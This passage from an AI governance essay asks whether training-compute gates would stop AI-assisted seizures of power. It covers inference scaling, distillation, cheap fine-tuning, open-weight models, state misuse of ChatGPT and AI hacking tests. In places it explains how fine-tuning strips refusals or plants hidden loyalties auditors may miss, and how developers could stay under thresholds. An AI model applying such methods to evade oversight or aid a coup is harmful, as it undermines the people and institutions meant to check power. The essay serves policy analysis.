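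Other cases from 2025 and 2026 are smaller. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies who asked ChatGPT to help write proposals for surveillance tools, but not to do the surveillance. One proposed tool would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another group of accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and also wanted help designing systems to monitor social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that a Russian group used ChatGPT to promote a fake research institute, with a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia, but reached relatively small audiences.

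In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind an influence operation of what it rated as the most serious type it had yet disrupted. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees did not know whom they worked for, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They mainly used OpenAI's models to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use the models to write propaganda. An Iranian operation banned at the same time had placed almost 100 articles under invented authors' names. The employees and the editors who accepted the articles gave these operations reach that generated text alone had not achieved.

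OpenAI sees only what people do on its own service, so its reports contain little information about governments that run models on their own hardware. Nearly all of these cases also involve governments that already hold power firmly and want to keep it or weaken foreign critics. They are good evidence that existing models are useful for repression, but weaker evidence that the models would help a newcomer take over.

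### What more copies would not add

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, and a million more copies would mostly have failed too. Repetition does help a model that succeeds occasionally. Claude Mythos Preview finished the easier network in 3 of 10 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, ten copies would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. But failed attempts can expose the attacker. A company's security staff may notice the failed intrusions before one succeeds, and a plotter who approaches the wrong general may be stopped before approaching another.

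Some work also has to happen in order. If a twentieth of a project must be done in sequence, even unlimited copies can finish it at most 20 times faster than one copy. Screening messages and attacking thousands of networks are easy to divide because each person's messages, or each network, can be handled separately. A coup is much harder to divide because each move has to wait for other people to react.

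Physical force still comes mostly from people. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's City Brain had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. If officers stopped answering such alerts, a leader would know whom to arrest but have no one to do it. Officers often do comply. Ryan and colleagues recount that police in Xinjiang had orders to follow the region's surveillance software without question, even though early versions wrongly marked some people as high-risk. Running many copies of a model reduces the number of analysts, censors and clerks who must agree to take part and who might otherwise leak or object. It does little to reduce the need for armed people, at least until robots become much more reliable.

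The largest deployments are hard to keep secret. The fleet in the example needs technicians, suppliers and a building that neighbours will notice, but the 190 chips that could screen 50 million people would fit in an ordinary server room. OpenAI learned that Chinese police were running models on their own machines only because someone involved edited the paperwork with ChatGPT instead of the local models.

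## Can extra inference replace a larger training run?

Someone with a trained model and plenty of chips can run more copies of the model, which gets more work done at the same quality. They can also use more compute on each task, known as inference scaling, which can let the model solve problems it would otherwise fail. Inference scaling causes more trouble for a training gate, because the gate uses training compute as a guide to what a model can do. If extra inference compute has the same effect as extra training compute, a developer can stay under the threshold and make up the difference afterwards.

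A model can use the extra compute to write out long working before it answers, called a chain of thought, or to make many attempts and keep the best one. Developers train reasoning models to be good at long working through reinforcement learning, a form of further training that rewards correct answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the older model he assumed it was built from. Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher on hard maths problems, and 28 of those points came from chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Longer working accounted for 63 per cent of the gain on graduate-level science questions and 92 per cent on a maths contest.

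Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that reinforcement learning used about 1 per cent of total training compute for the first reasoning models, although xAI's Grok 4 later used roughly as much for reinforcement learning as for the original training. A gate based only on total FLOP would therefore have barely detected the step that made the early gains possible.

### Ord's argument, and what it costs to act on it

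In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling could "derail" governing AI through training thresholds. In his October revision, he wrote that it complicates them. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like a model trained with 10^27. Ord expected the problem to appear first on a few important tasks, where an actor could afford to multiply the compute by 100,000. Existing techniques often reach a point where more compute stops helping, but he thought developers were finding ways to scale further before reaching it. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model.

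Ord did not conclude that regulators should drop thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with the most compute.

Using more compute per task also reduces the number of copies a fleet can run. If each task took 10,000 times as much compute, as in Ord's example, the earlier fleet of 11,600 H100s could run 120 copies instead of an ideal 1.2 million. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old could have solved in a couple of minutes.

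For a would-be autocrat, extra inference is an affordable way to improve a handful of decisive operations but a poor way to improve mass repression. Screening the messages of 50 million people took about 190 chips, so using 100 times the compute per person would take 19,000, more than the whole fleet. Using 100 times the compute for one attack like those in the Zero Energy test would raise its cost from $168 to under $17,000, which any government could pay.

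The penalty also shrinks with time. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold penalty would disappear in two to three years. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the cheap models, which seem more brittle than the large ones they imitate.

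### The exchange rate

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. For each technique, they drew curves showing which combinations of the two give the same performance. The curves are roughly L-shaped, so at either end a developer can keep adding one kind of compute and save almost none of the other. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut training or inference compute by about a factor of ten in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

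Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces earlier estimates of how much training compute extra inference can replace. The estimates that matter most for gating training runs concern repeated sampling, in which the model produces many answers and something picks out a good one. If answers are hard to check, sampling can replace at most ten times the training compute, using about 28 times the inference. If they are easy to check, as with a program that either passes its tests or fails, sampling can replace up to 1,000 times the training compute, but this takes a million times the inference, which would occupy the whole fleet with a single task.

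Some of the other techniques could not help a developer stay under a threshold. Pruning, for example, removes weights from a trained model so that it takes less compute to run. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that models of the time already used the least training compute this tradeoff allowed, so developers could use pruning only to save inference compute. They also gave no figure for chains of thought, which became the main form of inference scaling a year later.

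An older study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), found that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15 for the same performance. Games suit this kind of experiment because the score is unambiguous and the program can always search further ahead, advantages that most political and military problems lack.

### Checking the figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude

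The most direct evidence on reasoning models is Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis, written on a fellowship at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on training thresholds. It combines public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by training compute and by the number of tokens produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. The four benchmarks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), a maths contest, a very hard general exam and a test of reasoning over long documents.

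Returns to extra inference diminished in every half-year of the data, and beyond some number of tokens the scores stopped rising. Models with more training compute also stayed ahead throughout. Ruiloba Portilla therefore concluded that Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 was less worrying than it looked, and that thresholds remained useful.

The post states that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes roughly 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but its own data give a smaller increase. To score 0.7 on the science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or 14.4 times as many (1.16 orders of magnitude).

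| Estimate | Evidence | Extra inference that replaces 10 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Board games | 15 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Sampling, answers expensive to check | 28 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Sampling, answers cheap to check | 100 times |
| Ord, *How Well Does RL Scale?* | Rounded from Jones and Epoch AI | 32 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | Science questions | 25 times |
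| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | Science questions | 14 times |

Even a factor of 14 may overstate how many more chips an actor needs, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models took nine times the training compute of the smaller but has only 1.4 times the active parameters. If that pair is typical, generating 14 times as many tokens with a smaller model would take about ten times as many FLOP.

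These figures are imprecise. The 14 comes from one score on one benchmark, and most training compute values for closed models are estimates because developers seldom disclose them. The bands also mix models of different ages, and newer models get more out of each token, which could push the ratio either way. A more serious problem for a gate is that the analysis does not cover repeated sampling and filtering, where Villalobos and Atkinson found the longest range.

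Ruiloba Portilla's conclusions also conflict in places. The larger gpt-oss model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token as the smaller one on a scientific programming benchmark, while the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. That suggests extra inference replaces training less well on hard problems, yet the post's closing section claims it works best there. Ruiloba Portilla also reports no consistent trend in the gain per token over time, but later warns that the gains are steepening on some benchmarks. The data seem too limited to settle either point.

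### Where the extra compute helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports a more controlled test, run at AISI. Models released between April 2025 and April 2026 got far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow and could submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though the gain varied considerably between models and the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. On one software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget also added only 0.3 points.

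All ten models tested on hacking exercises were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses such results to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in code, hacking and maths, and may be smaller where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable.

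The routes to power differ in the same way. A model can check whether a hacking attempt worked and try again if it failed. A plotter who wants to turn the generals against the president can't test the plan like this, because there is only one chance to carry it out. The experiments provide little evidence about political strategy, but there is no good reason to expect the gains on hacking exercises to carry over to it.

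Newer models also benefited more from large token budgets. They solved harder tasks more reliably, although they did not always need fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the later ones. This supports a gate, because the models that benefit most from inference tend to come from later and usually larger training runs. It also means that a ceiling measured on today's models will probably be too low for next year's, even if nobody crosses the threshold in between.

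Better techniques can also raise the limit on what extra inference can achieve. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a method that runs many chains of thought and combines them. With this method, a Qwen model of about 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's much more expensive o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and Altman work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and they too think inference can replace training only within limits.

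### Training on a model's own outputs

Ord also worries that a developer could use extra inference to train a better model. The developer lets a model work at great length on many problems, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model of similar size to produce answers of that quality without the long working. It then repeats the process with each new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification is the extra inference and distillation is the training that makes the gain permanent.

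DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by training on the results of its own search. It started with a network that knew nothing about Go and used it to guide a search through thousands of possible positions before each move. The search played better than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, then searched again with the improved network. Within 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, while the best humans were rated in the low 3,000s. Without the search, it was still rated 3,055, about professional level.

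A gate could miss most of the compute in such a loop. Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens of excellent training text from a model with 100 billion active parameters, and the model writes 100 tokens of working and rejected drafts for every token the developer keeps. At 2 x 10^11 FLOP per token, generating the text takes 2 x 10^25 FLOP. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training on the finished text once takes 6 x 10^23 FLOP. A rule that counted only the training would cover 3 per cent of the total compute. Ord reads the EU's threshold as counting inference done for training, but keyholders could apply such a rule only if they knew where the text came from. A company that already uses its model for its own programming and research will have plenty of good answers on file to train on without planning a data-generation run.

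A low threshold on post-training (further training of an existing model) would catch more. MIRI's draft treaty would ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and the run in this example is six times that size.

Whether the loop works for language models is unclear. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 on many outputs of o1, but wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had been seen to use the full method successfully. The process might stop improving after a few rounds, or work only in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. There is better evidence for the more limited practice of training small models on a stronger model's reasoning, which Epoch AI counts among the reasons the cost of a given ability falls so fast. But copying an ability into a cheaper model is much easier than surpassing the best existing model.

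Ruiloba Portilla looked for traces of the loop in public data and found that its preconditions are in place. An influential 2022 study estimated the best model size for a given training budget, and model size relative to that optimum has been falling by about 42% a year as developers train on more text. The cost of running one set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Small models and cheap inference would make it affordable to generate training text in bulk, but any company with millions of customers wants them anyway. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to build small models, which is that a developer who plans to use a lot of inference does best to train a smaller model for longer. So the trends would look much the same if no laboratory had closed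 the loop.

### Rules that take account of inference

Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that AI rules have not kept up with the gains from extra inference. Models under a threshold can match frontier ability by using more inference, and safety tests at one fixed inference budget miss what a model does at a larger one. Auditors often cannot see a model's reasoning, and what they do see may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

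The main example of extra inference replacing a larger training run is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 x 10^24 FLOP to train, well under the EU's threshold of 10^25, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But both models use long chains of thought, so inference alone cannot explain how R1 caught up. More efficient training methods may explain more of it, and they would let developers train capable models under a fixed threshold even if nobody scaled up inference.

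The paper proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one request, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and log the model's full working in high-risk uses. The testing rule is the most practical. The EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference into account, according to Ord, though only for models that the Act covers. A cap on each request would do much less, because an agent can make hundreds of requests on one task, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges. None of these rules would do much about a chief executive who can use the company's chips directly instead of through the service customers use. For open-weight models, the paper instead proposes a statement in the model's documentation.

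### How far past the line?

Suppose a gate is set at 10^26 FLOP and a developer trains a model just below it. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more training, so on suitable tasks the model could perform like one trained with 3 x 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. At the same rates, 100 times more inference would match 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP of training, but on many tasks performance would level off first. Gains past that point are available only where answers are easy to check, and they take so much compute that very few copies could run.

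Keyholders could allow for this by setting the gate lower. If they wanted to control everything that performs like a 10^26 run, a gate at 10^25 would leave a margin of one order of magnitude, but it would also bring in many more developers. Ord considers a combined rule that would cover all models above 10^26 and those above about 10^24 trained to use long inference. He concedes that it would blur the clear line that makes thresholds workable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference compute in one measure of ability, but a keyholder deciding before the run starts cannot know how much inference people will use afterwards.

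If the gate held every developer to the same training limit, their models would be roughly equal, and the developer with the most chips for inference could get the best answers. Forethought's worry about a few people controlling most of the inference compute would then matter more. A company with 100,000 chips could use ten times as much compute on each hard problem as a rival with 10,000, and neither would need a keyholder's approval after the training run.

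## What do cheap fine-tuning and open-weight models make possible?

Extra inference gets more out of a model without changing it. Anyone who has the weights can also change the model, and an important change can take very little compute.

### The price of changing a model

Training on one token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, because working out how each weight should move adds roughly 4 to the 2 that inference needs. Suppose someone takes a model with 100 billion active parameters and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, about 75 million words, going through the text three times:

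100 billion x 100 million x 3 x 6 = 1.8 x 10^20 FLOP

That is about 550,000 times less than 10^26. One H100 at full speed would take 50 hours to do it, and the 11,600-chip fleet in the earlier example would take 15 seconds. One H100 could not hold a model this large, so the job would run on a server or two for several hours. At a few dollars per chip-hour, it would cost hundreds of dollars. Writing or collecting 75 million words of good examples would probably cost far more.

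No compute threshold could sensibly be set low enough to cover this job. Even MIRI's draft treaty only starts to require approval at 10^22 FLOP, which is 55 times the size of this job. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would cover two days' work on a single chip, and many students and small firms run jobs of that size.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this holds even for open-weight models that resist clever prompting. Fine-tuning can also give a model a hidden loyalty, though only a narrow one, using a tiny fraction of the data that went into the original model, as Lamerton and Roger did with their Qwen models. Controls outside the model, such as a company's monitoring of its own service, can still work after fine-tuning, according to Ansari,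 but they don't apply to a model that someone runs on their own chips.

### An experiment on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how much small modifications can add to a politically useful skill. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after a text conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which side to argue and usually which of eight strategies to use. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

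The models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which took about 7 x 10^21 FLOP to train, to Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 x 10^26. Hackenburg and colleagues could therefore compare the benefit of a larger training run with that of changes that need less compute.

| Change | Average gain, in percentage points of opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| Same model size, newer post-training by OpenAI (GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025) | 3.50 |
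| Picking the best of 12 or more candidate replies, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Picking the best of 12 or more candidate replies, closed frontier models | 0.63 |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning open-weight models on earlier successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 further conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and the fine-tuned model picked the best one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had taken roughly 50 times as much compute to train. At 1.59 points for each tenfold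 increase in compute, a developer would need a training run about 29 times larger to gain the same 2.32 points from scale alone.

Hackenburg told the University of Oxford that people can fine-tune very small public models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. But fine-tuning the small model itself added next to nothing. The gain came from extra inference guided by a judge model that was itself large and proprietary. A propagandist copying the method today could probably build the judge from an open-weight model, since the best of these now score well above GPT-4o on general tests. Compute would not be the obstacle either. The judge was trained on 56,283 conversations, which at perhaps 2,000 tokens each come to about 110 million tokens, close to the amount in the calculation above. The main difficulty would be collecting that many conversations with people who report their opinions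 along the way.

The method also did much less for models that a leading company had already trained heavily. Cheap changes brought a weak model up to the level of a strong one but did not push strong models far beyond that level.

The political value of these gains is harder to judge. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, and around 40 per cent of that shift remained a month later. But the participants were paid to chat, while a real campaign has to persuade strangers to start a conversation, and most of the influence operations that OpenAI exposed never found an audience. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an opponent could use fact-checking against them. On the other hand, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four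 world champions, and cites reports that campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

Hackenburg and colleagues began with two opposite worries. If persuasiveness grew quickly with model size, whoever controlled the largest models would gain an advantage over everyone else. If small models could be made persuasive, almost anybody could use them, including people with bad intentions. The results mostly support the second worry. Gating training runs would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI from a would-be autocrat, but the autocrat would not have a monopoly on it.

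### How the law counts a modification

European and Californian law count fine-tuning differently. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, and the new provider then only has to document the modification. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The example job would need more than 18,000 times as much compute to reach the higher threshold and about 185 times as much to reach the lower one.

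The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that anything the original developer later does to its own model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The developer's existing duties continue, but an executive who had the company's model quietly adjusted would not trigger any new procedure.

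California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP, the example job would raise the total by less than two parts in a million. The cumulative count matters when the further training is very large, for instance if a developer stopped a run at 9 x 10^25 FLOP and then used 2 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 x 10^26.

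A training gate would face the same choice, and both options have problems. If keyholders counted each run separately, a developer could divide the work into runs that each fell under the threshold. Ansari cites a study by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to get frontier ability while staying below a threshold, and three of them build on an existing model by fine-tuning it, reusing parts of it or enlarging it. If keyholders counted the running total instead, they would have to sign off on every adjustment to a model already over the threshold, including the hundreds of small ones that a company's researchers make in a normal month, and would soon be signing without looking. A minimum size for each addition would help, perhaps with a yearly limit on total additions to stop developers from splitting up the work, but any practical rule would still exempt the 50-hour job.

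### How far behind open-weight models are

Any threshold on modifications is harder to enforce when the weights are public, because people can get them without asking the developer. The capabilities this makes available depend on how good open-weight models are. Researchers usually measure how far these models trail closed ones by how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

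The newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the frontier as of 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In April, CAISI had put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. AISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give separate figures for hacking.

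| Measured | By | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
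| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model scored 75 per cent on a well-known public set of programming problems, against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 42 against 78 on an unpublished test that CAISI had written. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model would do on tasks that nobody has set before, and most of what a plotter wants done is new in that way.

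It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure for hacking abilities has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for earlier open-weight models, while Epoch AI's average for general ability grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and American companies stop others from training on their models' outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

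These disagreements hardly matter to someone who needs only last year's capabilities, since even a ten-month gap is less than a year. GPT-5.2 was at or near the frontier in December 2025, and since June 2026 anyone has been able to download GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about as capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, finished a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The strongest closed models were still far better, completing an average of 28.5 of the attack's 32 steps to Kimi K3's 17. They also managed the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of 41 browser flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

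If the lag of four to seven months between frontier and open-weight models holds for hacking, then by about the middle of 2027 somebody will release an open-weight model that can repeat GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the Zero Energy network.

A training gate at frontier scale would not have covered the training of these models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 x 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability than Grok 4, a July 2025 model that took an estimated 5 x 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Kimi K2.5 was below the EU and American thresholds, and only MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped it.

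Further training can also improve the best public model without a new model being trained from scratch. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning. The July model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and the October model, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. The additional training took more than a 50-hour job.

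Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 35 H100s, so the practical minimum is five eight-chip servers, which would cost about $1.25 million at the price MIRI assumes. A police force or a large company could afford that, but most individuals would have to rent the chips or use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year or less.

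### Who gains when everybody has the weights

Nobody can gate an open-weight model that is already on thousands of computers. ChatGPT could refuse to plan the smear campaign against Takaichi, but no company could block requests to the models that Chinese police reportedly ran on their own machines. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

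The same openness works against one of Forethought's three risk factors, exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A leader who can pressure a handful of AI companies might have them close an opposition party's accounts or hand over its staff's queries. Neither would work against a party that ran its own copy of an open-weight model, and newspapers, courts and small countries can protect themselves the same way. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists among the benefits that users keep their data to themselves and that no provider can alter the model or switch it off.

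Which effect is larger depends on what the two sides are fighting over. Public weights help the weaker side most when a decent model and a modest number of chips are enough. Lawyers challenging an unlawful decree, journalists going through leaked procurement records, and volunteers checking election returns all need a model that reads their documents well. Five servers would be enough for all of them, and a thousand more would add little.

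The side with more chips regains the advantage when the quantity of inference decides the outcome. Suppose a government has 10,000 chips and its opponents have 40, and both run the same public model. The government can run 250 times as many copies, or use 250 times as much compute on each hard problem. At the rates in the previous section, where 14 to 32 times more inference substitutes for ten times more training, that is like having a model trained with 40 to 120 times as much compute, at least on tasks, such as hacking, where the gains from more inference do not soon level off.

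A government would have an advantage over its opponents in repression even if both had the same number of chips. An opposition movement might conceivably afford the roughly 190 H100s that could screen the messages of 50 million people, but it would have neither access to those messages nor police to act on the results. Public models remove the need for a cooperative AI company, which may have been the last outside party able to refuse a government that already has the police and the data.

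In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders had the same model and could have learned from it that the flaws were serious, but users were exposed until the update arrived. A public model therefore helps defenders who patch quickly, but it also helps attackers against anyone who patches slowly, including many governments. According to Maier, Moonshot AI reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write such attacks before publishing its weights. That slows attackers somewhat, but it also gives defenders a weaker tool, and anyone with the weights can try to train the skill back in.

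The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese public models can behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and describes their free distribution as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The committee has political reasons to stress this, but public models from other countries could also be untrustworthy. If a country's army, parliament and main newspapers all relied on one free model with a hidden loyalty, the result would be close to Forethought's shared-adviser coup. Auditors can at least examine published weights, though Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that they might find nothing.

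Public weights are least useful for stopping a plotter inside a leading AI company when AI progress is fastest. Raschka compares only public models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, which an executive would use. If a few months' lead means slightly better prose and code, rivals with Kimi K3.1 Pro could still resist. If AI systems were doing most of the company's research and each month brought a large jump, a three-month-old model might be no help, and the company would also own more chips than anyone trying to stop it.

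## What would a training gate still prevent?

AI helps a plotter overcome opposition only if the opposition cannot match it. The plotter's advantage may come from having more chips or controlling the police, and a training gate does nothing about either. But it can help prevent an advantage that comes from having a model nobody else has. The best argument for gating training alone is that such models have so far come from new training runs, better training methods or both.

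A finished model's capabilities do not stay exclusive for long. An open-weight model repeated Claude Mythos Preview's attack on AISI's small test network within about three months. Someone who stopped at today's best model would soon face opponents with a similar one, so staying ahead would require training new models. The keyholders could refuse each of those training runs.

Forethought argues that exclusive access also worsens the other two risk factors. A chief executive with far better AI than the auditors could hide a loyalty that they could not detect. A head of state could use superior strategic advice to work out how to get loyal systems into the army. If keyholders kept the leading developer within a few months of its rivals, auditors would at least have tools of similar quality.

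### Few enough to examine

Keyholders can examine training runs one at a time only if there are few runs. Epoch AI's mid-2025 count lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Only two have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 x 10^26 is speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The middle figures imply about 20 new models in 2026, or one every two to three weeks.

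Outsiders can't easily check that projection. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that researchers have no compute estimate for half of the models they track, including almost every leading model of the past year, and that existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Keyholders could check it more easily, because developers know the figures and would have to declare them.

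Twenty reviews a year is manageable. Nobody could review the use of finished models in the same way, since OpenAI alone serves about a billion people. But the number of training reviews would grow, because the same projection reaches 235 models by the start of 2030, or nearly 70 new ones a year from 2027 onwards. The gate's compute threshold could instead rise with the frontier. In a typical past year, only three models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and on current trends Epoch AI expects 11 such models in 2030.

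### Better methods and a sinking threshold

Better training methods are a reason to lower the gate's compute threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A gate at 10^26 would not have covered most of these models. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, according to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

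Large training runs may still matter for the strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" models could be true even if Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that one of these, Fable 5, took about 3 x 10^26 FLOP, and that methods new in 2026 would reduce that to about 10^26.

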